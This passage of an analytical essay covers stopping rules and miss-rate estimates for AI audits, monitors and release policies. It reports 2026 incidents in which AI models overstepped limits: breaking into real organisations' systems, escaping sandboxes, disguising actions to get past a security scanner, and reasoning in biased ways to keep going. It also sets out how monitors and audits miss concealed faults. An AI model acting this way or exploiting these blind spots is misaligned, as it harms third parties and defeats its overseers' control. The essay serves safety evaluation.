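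Testing a monitor on real faults that staff have already found avoids an artificially easy test, but it can underestimate the miss rate because it leaves out the faults staff didn't find. Suppose staff find 40 cases and the monitor catches 30 of them, for an estimated miss rate of 25%. If the records contain another 20 cases too subtle for either to catch, the true miss rate is 50%, or 30 of 60. Planted faults don't have this problem, because the people who planted them know about every one.

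### Are planted faults like natural ones?

The main objection to these trials is that planted faults may be easier to find than faults that emerge during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this. Each of their models learned one narrow behaviour, and earlier research found that such training leaves readable traces in a model's activations. Treutlein and colleagues stress that their sabotaging models were overt and sometimes stated their goal. They write that models which underperform subtly, conceal their aims or recognise an audit would be much harder to catch.

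Results from probes directly support the objection. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector scored 0.90 to 1.00 on deception prompted by an instruction, but 0.53 to 0.72 on deception that arose without one. A miss rate measured only on prompted lies would have greatly understated how often the detector missed spontaneous ones.

Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models never had to reason about it. A model that learns to underperform on its own might have to plan it in writing, where a monitor could read it. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to repeat a falsehood may come to believe it or say it by reflex. A lie detector that does not flag the falsehood is then correct, and counting this as a miss understates the detector's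 accuracy. The team therefore checked their own models' written reasoning for signs that the model knew the truth.

Nobody knows which planted faults most resemble natural ones, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every audit method on models trained in many different ways. Overt sabotage is the easiest planted fault to catch, so an audit that misses it is too weak to rely on, whatever natural faults are like. Even when an audit does catch it, the detection rate is best treated as an upper limit for faults that are better hidden.

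If an audit finds 90% of overt faults and 20% of concealed ones, and real faults are equally likely to be of either kind, it misses 45% of faults overall. With a 10% prior probability that the model has a fault and no false alarms, a clean result lowers that probability to 4.8%. Someone who had tested the audit only on overt faults would calculate 1.1%. About 89% of the missed faults would be concealed ones. A second clean run of the same audit would lower the probability only to 3.5%, even if the two runs missed faults independently within each kind. The next check should therefore be one that has found concealed faults in a blind trial.

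## Failures in 2026 that pre-release checks had missed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests, which record a model's reasoning and actions in each run, to find out whether Claude had done anything similar. Unlike someone running a trial with planted faults, Anthropic did not know how many faults there were to find.

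The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine belonging to a fictional company and retrieve hidden text. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access in some runs.

### Three incidents, then a fourth

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The six runs made up three incidents, because four involved the same company. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began, identified the incidents the next day and notified the organisations three days after that. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

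Three incidents were enough to justify stopping the tests and warning the victims, and more searching would only have delayed both. But to rule out a fourth, Anthropic would have needed a complete list of the runs in which Claude could reach the internet, and an estimate of how often its search recognised an incident. It had searched the runs in which it believed Claude could have had access, but the incidents had happened because the company and its testing partner were wrong about whether Claude had access.

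The list was incomplete. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic had used an AI agent for the first search because it had so many transcripts and wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while assembling records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It contained a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January 2026. In July, Anthropic had written that the earliest incidents dated from April, which was true only of the transcripts it had searched.

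Repeating the first scan would never have revealed the fourth incident, because the scan did not cover the transcripts containing it. The gap was discovered because a different task required a fuller list. Comparing the scanned transcripts with an independent record of every run, such as the testing partner's logs, might have revealed the gap in July.

There had also been reason for doubt earlier, in March, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. The January incident was already in Anthropic's files by then. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. It thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more.

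### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic then widened the search about 3,400-fold, to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all of the transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with many tests unrelated to cybersecurity and records from training. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review. The two stages found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

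Finding known cases again is a useful test of a search. If the search had missed one of the four incidents, Anthropic would have had good reason to distrust it. But finding all four is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate as low as 47%, by the same calculation as for planted faults. Counting the seven affected runs instead of the four incidents would raise that lower bound to 65%, but four of those runs were attacks by the same model on the same company, so they are hardly separate tests.

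A low detection rate matters only if there is something left to find, and the search provides some evidence about that too. Suppose the records contain two further incidents, and the search detects each incident independently with the same probability d. The probability that it finds all four known incidents and misses both of the others is

d⁴ × (1 − d)².

With two further incidents, this probability is at most 2.2%, which it reaches when the detection rate d is two-thirds. With one further incident, the maximum is 8.2%. On these assumptions, Anthropic could be 95% confident that the records contain at most one more incident, even without knowing the detection rate.

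The assumption that known and unknown incidents are equally easy to detect is doubtful, because the people who designed the search knew the four cases and would probably have changed any design that missed them. If the search was bound to find those four, finding them is no evidence that it would find others. The search found nothing new, but how strongly that suggests no others exist depends on its detection rate for unknown incidents, which nobody has measured. At a rate of 90%, it would miss one further incident 10% of the time. At 30%, it would miss one 70% of the time, and if there were three, it would miss all of them 34% of the time.

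Each stage may miss certain kinds of incident. The first stage set aside about 472 million transcripts, so any incident among them never reached Claude. Checking a random sample of these would help very little. If ten of the transcripts set aside contained an incident, Anthropic would have to read about a quarter of them all to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten.

The second stage relied on Claude's reading of the transcripts. Anthropic tested an offline monitor, a language model that reads transcripts after the event, and found that it would probably have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Claude did flag that incident in the large search, but it was one of the cases the designers already knew about.

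A fairer test would keep some cases secret from the search's designers. For example, Anthropic could have had people who knew only about the three July incidents build the search, then checked whether it found the January one. It could also have planted transcripts altered to include other models, other kinds of harm, and reasoning that downplays the harm. As with audits of models, the search would have to find 29 out of 29 different planted cases to show a detection rate above 90%.

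Without such a test, the large search was a good reason to stop repeating that search, but not to close the investigation. Anthropic did sign an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. A separate review appeared five days later. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR describes as "relatively lightweight", Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined only the company's August risk report.

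The result of the large search also applies only above a certain severity. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and some involved websites of American government agencies. Anthropic judged the further cases significantly less severe than the four incidents and found that they had done little harm. They are consistent with the September result, but would have surprised someone who remembered it as "the search found nothing else".

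### The first explanation

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, and the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. On this account, Claude attacked real systems because it mistook them for part of the exercise. The company was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models, an internal research model, stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real.

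The explanation mattered for deciding when to stop investigating. If the only fault was an open internet connection, closing it would fix the problem, just as Volkswagen's recall was supposed to fix the cars. Anthropic later tested the explanation and withdrew much of it in September. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

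During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly described what it was seeing as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its steps. When fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw the same outputs one at a time, they judged that 79% came from real systems. The model could recognise the evidence, but during the task it interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue.

The researchers also restarted the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to a harmful plan, and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with the plan stayed at about 45%. If a mistaken belief had been the only cause, correcting it should have reduced the harmful actions.

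The mistaken belief still played some part. When the researchers stated explicitly that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 always abandoned its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. A notice forbidding access reduced the share of runs in which the model interacted with the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero.

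The internal research model's encouraging behaviour was also hard to reproduce. When the researchers reran the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. Anthropic had warned in July against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases, and this one may have been luck.

The company now attributes the incidents to two alignment problems as well as the misconfiguration. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The company found no sign that the models had goals of their own or tried to hide what they had done.

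### Why the pre-release audit gave no warning

Anthropic had seen milder forms of both problems and described them in earlier system cards. Its audit failed to show how severe they could become because it had never included a cybersecurity exercise that showed signs of being both simulated and real and that could not be solved within the permitted limits. The runs in the incidents also lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the company is now adapting its tests to cover tasks with thousands of steps.

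Anthropic was nevertheless recording evidence of the fault, because the incidents happened in cybersecurity tests that it regularly runs before releasing models. Those tests measured ability, and few people or monitors were checking the transcripts for bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk tests but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It does not give the sample size, but a random 10% sample would have a 53% chance of missing all six of the runs found in July.

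The same post reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so models kept training in those environments for longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects that environments that reward cheating contributed to the incidents. A dismissed alarm can end an investigation just as a clean result can, so the miss rate has to include alarms that reviewers wrongly dismiss.

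Another warning came from Anthropic's comparison of two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained partly in environments meant to teach respect for limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded only giving up, and the other was trained without them. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and it became Mythos 5.

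Anthropic now considers this a mistake. A difference within the usual variation is reassuring only if the tests would have detected a difference large enough to matter. This is why *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends equivalence tests over reports of "no significant difference". In a later experiment, Anthropic trained a version of the model with a broader set of these environments. That version averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for Mythos 5.

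### What the new tests showed

For its September assessment, Anthropic built simulated scenarios based on that summer's incidents, including the one at OpenAI. An automated auditor ran each model through them. The table gives the share of runs in which a model misbehaved.

| Model | Severely harmful action in an impossible capture-the-flag task | Attempt to escape the test environment | Attack on a simulated Hugging Face |
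|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 variant trained to cheat | – | – | 38% |

The figures in the first column come from 150 runs. Severely harmful actions include deceiving a person and breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5's rate was 82%, so two independent runs would have revealed the problem about 97% of the time. The pre-release audit therefore needed a different scenario, since thousands more runs of the old ones might have shown nothing.

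Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on this task, but no better than the older Opus 4.7. Anthropic warns against reading much into the models' exact ranking, because the results depend on how the automated auditor works. The auditor also tries to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in a fixed test.

It is also unclear what the remaining 31% and 33% mean for real use. Whenever the two newer models did something severely harmful, they had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They may have noticed flaws in the simulation, or they may still be too ready to believe whatever lets them continue. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI, which had its own incident while testing Mythos 5, also found it to be the most aggressive model tested. This makes the high figure for Mythos 5 less likely to be just a product of Anthropic's setup.

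The last column contains the best-supported clean result of the three. None of the released models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic also ran the scenario on a variant of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in environments that reward cheating. The variant attacked in 38% of runs, so the scenario can reveal at least one kind of fault. A model that attacked at the same rate would have only a 3.5% chance of completing seven independent runs without an attack. But Mythos 5 had a clean record here and a very bad one in the first column, so even a clean result backed by a positive control, such as this variant, is weak evidence about other situations.

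### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI found a similar gap in its tests by letting its staff use a model under supervision. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) is about this model, an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

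OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not shown what the model would do when something blocked its way. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to work in. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the task instructions called for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted the results publicly. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised it and told the user it was doing so to get past the scanner.

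Tests designed for shorter tasks can easily miss such behaviour. If a model starts looking for a way around a restriction only after half an hour of failure, a thousand 20-minute tests would all come back clean, despite totalling more than 300 hours. OpenAI's controls also judged actions one at a time, so they could miss a series of acceptable steps that led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

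OpenAI paused internal access because of incidents like these. It didn't need to know how often they happened, since a single clear case is enough to disprove the claim that a model stays within its sandbox. Showing that the model was safe to use again was harder. Before restoring access, the company

- built new tests from the failures it had seen
- trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks
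- added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task and can pause it and alert the user
- gave users a better view of what the model was doing and more control over it.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It concluded that it could restore limited access.

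Like Anthropic's large search, the replays tested known cases, and the people who built the safeguards knew those cases too. OpenAI also acknowledges that, because of chance and imperfect reconstruction, the model did not always attempt the same misbehaviour again. Only replays in which the model misbehaves can test whether the monitor catches it. OpenAI does not publish how many such replays there were, what share of them the safeguards caught, or a pass mark set in advance.

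In *openai shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi objects that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". The objection is strong where the developer trains and tests on the same failures. The model may learn to avoid those failures while the tendency behind them remains, and it will then pass the tests. OpenAI replies in part that improvements on its new tests led to safer behaviour in actual use, but it gives no figures. Keeping some of the observed failures out of training and using them only for the final test would have provided better evidence.

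OpenAI restored only limited access and kept monitoring the model rather than relying on the replays alone. By 20 July, after several weeks of renewed use, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. This clean result came from an active monitor, but its strength as evidence depends on how many long tasks the monitor observed and how often it misses such attempts.

### A monitor that was not running

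On the same day, OpenAI's investigators linked suspicious activity on OpenAI's network to the break-in at Hugging Face. The models responsible had been taking cybersecurity tests. OpenAI already had monitors reading models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal use of coding agents. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

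The lack of alarms from these monitors was therefore not a clean result and should not have changed anyone's estimate of the risk. A company can check its monitors directly, whereas the searchers for Air France 447 could only guess whether the beacons were working. In every set of tests, the company can plant a transcript that should trigger an alarm, and treat the set as unmonitored if no alarm follows.

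OpenAI reports that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face's systems. This is again a test on a known case, which the company ran after studying the incident in detail.

People did see other warnings at the time. A team at OpenAI noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who later handled the response did not know how significant it was. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff investigated it and decided that the tests did not need to stop. OpenAI has since changed its policy so that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

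## What the cases share, and a rule for stopping or escalating

Under OpenAI's 30-minute limit, responders know in advance what to do when nobody can explain an alarm. Few investigations in the earlier cases had a rule that clear.

| Case | Who set the stopping rule, and when | Source of the miss rate | What defeated the check, or could | What closed or reopened the matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
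| Wald's sequential test | The investigator, before the first trial | Chosen in advance | Failures outside the count | The running ratio at a limit |
| Reactor software | The planners of the test, beforehand | Calculated from the number of demands | Tests that pass or fail together | Any failure lengthens the test |
| Suspected lung clots | Medical researchers, before the patient arrives | Three months of follow-up | Clots the scan cannot show | New symptoms |
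| Air France 447 | No fixed rule | Estimates | Beacons that were probably dead | A map that assumed dead beacons |
| MH370 | Three governments, during the search | Targets placed on the seabed | Not known | A "no find, no fee" offer |
| Volkswagen | Regulators, in a published test cycle | Nobody had measured it | Software that recognised the test | Road tests, then a failed recall |
| Audits of planted faults | Researchers, as a time limit | Counted on known faults | Concealment and unread evidence | The answer, revealed at the end |
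| Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 | No pass mark published in advance | Not measured | Unsearched records, monitors not running | Real break-ins and a fuller set of records |

When a clean result was wrong, repeating the same check would rarely have exposed the fault. Someone had to measure something different or look in a different place.

### Where the cases differ

Shells, reactor demands and patients come in large numbers, so investigators can estimate a miss rate by counting. But there was only one Flight 447, and a developer releases a particular model only once, so investigators have to estimate the miss rate from stand-ins, such as targets on the seabed or models with planted faults. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how closely the stand-ins resemble the real thing.

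Unlike a blood clot being scanned, a car or an AI model may react to being tested, and a stand-in for either may not react in the same way.

Doctors usually learn within three months whether they cleared a patient wrongly, and they can correct their rules. A developer may never learn that it released a model with a hidden aim, because the model may never meet a situation in which it acts on that aim, or nobody may trace the harm back to it. AI releases are harder to judge than most of the other cases for this reason, and because the system is unique and may react to the test. A rule for AI releases can't rely on later experience to correct a bad estimate, so it has to allow for the estimate being wrong from the start.

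### The rule in steps

1. Name the fault and the decision. "The model is unsafe" is too vague to test for. "The model sabotages safety research when it gets the chance" describes a fault that someone can plant, look for and count. The decision matters too, because a trial among a few employees needs less evidence than a public release.

2. Set the escalation threshold from the costs. As in medicine, the threshold odds are the cost of a needless delay divided by the cost of a miss.

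3. Put an upper bound on each check's miss rate. Testers should try the check on known or planted faults and use the highest miss rate compatible with the results. Finding six out of six different planted faults supports a miss rate of at most about 40%. If nobody has tried a check on known faults, its clean result should not lower the probability at all.

4. Allow for blind spots. For each kind of fault, ask which of the checks could show it. The share that none of them could show sets a floor that no number of clean runs can lower.

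5. Count independent kinds of check, not runs. Two checks are different kinds only if whatever makes one miss a fault does not affect the other. Two sets of prompts that a model recognises equally well as tests are one kind.

6. Escalate on certain findings, whatever the score. These are an anomaly that nobody can explain, a gap between the records that exist and the records someone checked, and a known case that the check fails to find again. All of them cast doubt on the miss rate, so a calculation based on that rate no longer means much.

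7. Give the clean result an expiry date, and list the changes that would end it sooner.

Developers often lack the numbers for the third step. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes how the company screened the training environments of Claude Mythos Preview for flaws that would reward cheating. The screening found many problems but missed some flawed environments, and the company had not quantified how well it worked. The problems it found show that it can detect such flaws, but not how many are likely to remain when it finds nothing.

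The fifth step also applies to a developer who repairs a model after each failed check and tries again. In *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, Cho and Sun (2026) study a similar loop, in which an AI system revises its answer until a checker gives it a good enough score. If a system that can't solve the task has at least a 1% chance of a misleadingly good score in each round, the chance that it releases a bad answer within 100 rounds is at least 63%.

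To remedy this, they collect wrong answers that scored unusually well and compare each new score with those. The comparisons update an e-process, a running measure of evidence, and the system releases an answer only when this measure reaches 1/α. If the system can't solve a task, the chance that it releases an answer anyway is at most α, provided that the collected failures score at least as well as those it meets later. A developer could similarly compare a retrained model's audit with audits of faulty models that almost passed.

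In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that audit findings include their assumptions and expire automatically when one no longer holds. They also recommend periodic reviews of things that change slowly (such as a company's governance), extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and continuous monitoring of whatever changes from day to day. A fixed expiry date alone would not be enough for a model that receives new tools the week after its audit.

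### A release decision worked through

Suppose a developer puts the probability that a new model has a particular dangerous fault at 5%, and judges a miss to be 200 times as bad as a needless delay. The threshold odds are 1 to 200, or a probability of about 0.5%. The developer runs three checks of different kinds, and all three come back clean.

| Check | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Probability of a fault afterwards |
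|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 0.44 | 2.3% |
| B | 50% | 5% | 0.53 | 1.2% |
| C | 60% | 2% | 0.61 | 0.75% |

The last column assumes that the checks miss faults independently. Even then, three clean results leave the probability above the threshold. Running all three again would lower it to 0.11%, if the second runs were also independent of the first.

Now suppose that 20% of possible faults are invisible to all three checks, perhaps because the model behaves well whenever its input looks like a test. The miss rates in the table apply only to the other 80%, as they would if the developer had measured them on planted faults that the checks can detect. A model with an invisible fault sets off alarms only as often as a model with no fault.

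| Of 10,000 such models | Visible fault | Invisible fault | Sound | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 400 | 100 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Clean on all three checks | 48 | 84 | 7,960 | 1.6% |
| Clean on all three, twice | 6 | 70 | 6,670 | 1.1% |
| Clean however often anyone repeats them | almost 0 | – | – | 1.0% |

The floor of 1.0% is twice the threshold. With a prior of 5%, repeating the check can bring the probability below this threshold only if the blind spot is smaller than about 9.5%. A developer who can't estimate the blind spot can at least ask whether it could plausibly be that small.

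The developer should therefore stop running these checks, because another round costs money and cannot change the decision. But stopping does not clear the model, so the record should state that testing with these checks has ended and that the model is still about three times above the threshold.

One way forward is to add a fourth check of a different kind. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it could miss at most about 28% of the remaining faults, visible and invisible alike, and still bring the probability below the threshold. Finding all nine of nine planted faults of each kind would support that miss rate. Finding only the invisible faults, even all of them, would not be enough, because too many visible faults would remain after a single round of the other three checks.

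If the fourth check misses only 15% of both kinds, a clean result lowers the probability to 0.26%, and the developer can clear the model for now. If updates, new tools and longer tasks then added 0.06 percentage points a month (an invented rate), the clearance would expire after about four months.

The other way is to restrict the release. At 1.6%, the odds of a fault are about 1 to 60. Releasing the model to a small group under close monitoring is therefore justified if the restrictions make missing a fault less than 60 times as bad as needlessly withholding that limited release. The evidence is the same, but the decision changes because a missed fault would do less harm. This holds only if the restrictions work against the fault in question. A monitor with the same blind spot as the three checks would do little to reduce the harm from a fault that none of them can detect.

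### "Cannot rule out" in developers' policies

Anthropic chose restrictions when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained at the time that the policy also required these safeguards for a model it had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" that capability threshold.

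Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the capability threshold for ASL-3 safeguards. According to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some proxy tests for weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic hadn't determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but "could not rule out the need", so it applied the safeguards while it continued its evaluation. The safeguards included classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model.

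The decision fits the rule well. The safeguards required moderate extra computing power and blocked some legitimate requests. These burdens are small compared with the harm of helping someone build a weapon, so even a low probability of that harm justifies them. Anthropic also reserved the right to remove the safeguards if later evidence showed the model was below the threshold.

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2026. Based on a few days of internal tests of Astra, a model then in development, the company concluded that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines this level partly as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and extended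 monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Waiting for certainty during the 25 days between the two announcements would have been risky.

"Cannot rule out" puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to avoid the safeguards, but it is not a complete stopping rule, because no finite number of tests can strictly rule anything out. Neither company said in its announcement how probable the capability had to be for the safeguards to apply, so an outsider can't tell whether the company would make the same decision about its next model.

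Anthropic's later experience shows how hard it is to resolve such doubts by testing. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" for biological risks. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such studies finish, so a clean result could already be out of date.

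Anthropic met the same difficulty with a threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling out that it had was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. It therefore published a sabotage risk report on the model, which its policy required only for models above the threshold.

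Later that month, Anthropic rewrote the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of 8 July, instead recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" that it has contained the risk. Anthropic commits to delay until it has such an argument only in certain circumstances, for example if it is clearly ahead of its competitors with a highly capable model. It reasons that a careful developer who pauses alone may let less careful ones take the lead. Under the rule, this makes delay more harmful and so raises the threshold, but it doesn't make a clean result stronger evidence.

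The policy requires more evidence as a risk "becomes harder to rule out". An argument that a model won't commit serious sabotage may at first rest mainly on what the model is unable to do. Later it will probably need some combination of monitoring, restricted access and evidence about the model's tendencies. The threshold for automated research is met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress for reasons that plausibly include automation. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, so each report's conclusions are due for replacement after roughly that long.

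But the policy does not fix the tests in advance. Anthropic gave up prespecified tests in 2024 because they might miss new risks. The incidents of 2026 support that reason, since the pre-release audit had used the wrong scenarios. However, a company that chooses its tests late can choose ones that give the result it wants. Anthropic could reduce this risk by fixing the threshold, the highest acceptable miss rate and the findings that require escalation in advance, while leaving the choice of tests open.

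OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is similar in its main features. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. In August 2026 the company announced that it would revise the framework because, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds.

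OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also shows how escalation can delay development and use more computing power. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and it was still holding back its largest planned training run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. It estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitored. A developer that refuses such measures is implicitly claiming that missing a problem would be less harmful, or less likely, than its policy suggests.

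### Must the developer prove safety?

*Shifting the burden of proof* argues that developers should have to provide evidence that a model is safe, rather than outside evaluators having to prove it dangerous. An undetected catastrophe would be far worse than a delay of years. Tests may never be able to detect every danger, especially in a model that hides its aims. Developers also have more money, expertise and access than the evaluators. The essay compares them with drug companies, which must gather evidence and wait for approval before selling a drug.

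The case is persuasive against a default that counts a model as safe when a small team finds nothing in a few weeks. That default rewards developers for giving evaluators poor access. The rule has the opposite effect because it gives a clean result no credit unless the check's miss rate has been measured, so a developer who wants the credit has to pay for the measurement.

Literal proof of safety is impossible, though, and drug regulators don't demand it either. A burden of proof needs a standard, and according to the essay, researchers don't yet have a concrete answer to what evidence would suffice. There is also a risk of counting the enormous harm of a miss twice, because the threshold already accounts for it. Someone who sets the threshold at 0.5% because a miss would be so harmful, and then rejects a well-supported estimate of 0.3% for the same reason, has in fact chosen a lower threshold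 and should say so.

### Bounded claims and hidden aims

Defenders of behavioural testing can cite the reactor software, where clean results on realistic demands gave a bound that anyone could check. Similar evidence is enough if a developer claims only that a model gives harmful answers to fewer than one in 1,000 prompts of a certain kind. Requiring a full account of the model's inner workings first would be wasteful.

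Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept behavioural tests as evidence for bounded claims, such as a limit on demographic bias. They object when laws and policies treat the same kind of test as evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, because a model that hides an objective during testing can produce the same results as a model without one. A safety claim can be true and still be what they call "fragile", meaning that independent parties can't reproduce the check or that the testers' observations don't support the developer's claim.

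Seth and Sankarapu also compare the access that 21 laws, policies and voluntary frameworks seem to assume with the access that outside evaluators usually get. In the seven cases they examine most closely, evaluators never have enough access to check every claim. They acknowledge that some of this coding is a matter of judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 documents against the original legal text.

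Seth and Sankarapu's argument shows that the likelihood ratio is 1 for a model that hides its aim perfectly. Behavioural tests can still give evidence about hidden aims in general, because some faulty models will hide them badly. If the prior probability of a fault is 5%, half of faulty models hide perfectly, and the tests eventually expose the rest, clean results can lower the probability to 2.6% but no further. That is useful evidence, but it would not clear a model at a threshold of 0.5%. The claim in their title is therefore right unless someone can show that perfect concealment is very rare.

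It is less clear whether their remedy would work. They propose a pilot in which a developer supports a claim with a probe, a comparison of the model before and after safety training, and an experiment that switches off internal components to see which ones matter. An outside verifier would reproduce all three in a sealed computing environment and publish the result even if the attempt failed. But the pilot would test claims that a model reliably does something, such as refusing to help with biological weapons, not the claim that a model has no hidden aim. They also write that full experiments of this kind on the largest models aren't yet practical in such an environment.

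The evidence for the remedy is also weaker than they suggest. They cite a probe that caught 95–99% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This appears to be the probe whose detection rate Cooney and colleagues later corrected to 73.2%. They also cite Anthropic's blind trial with four teams as a success for interpretability tools. But an ordinary search of the training data worked as well there, so the trial is better evidence for giving auditors more access than for any particular way of reading a model's internals.

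Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their proposal is that it might replace fragile behavioural evidence with fragile internal evidence. They answer that three kinds of evidence together are harder to game than any one alone, and that if the pilot fails, governments should ask for narrower claims. They would also revise their position if evaluators began routinely catching hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model. Trials with planted faults can test whether evaluators can do this, if the faults are well concealed.

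Another response is to rely on controls that limit harm whatever the model's aims are. Seth and Sankarapu object that many laws require an answer to a different question. They are right, but whether the controls limit harm may be the more useful question for a release decision. A developer who can't establish whether a model has a hidden aim may still be able to show that the model could do little to pursue one in a particular setting.

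### Priors and guesswork

The 5% prior in the example was arbitrary, and real developers have little better to go on, because nobody has a set of comparable models in which the share with hidden aims is known. A sceptic can fairly say that the final 1.6% is a guess multiplied by some measurements, and that the decimal point makes it look more reliable than it is.

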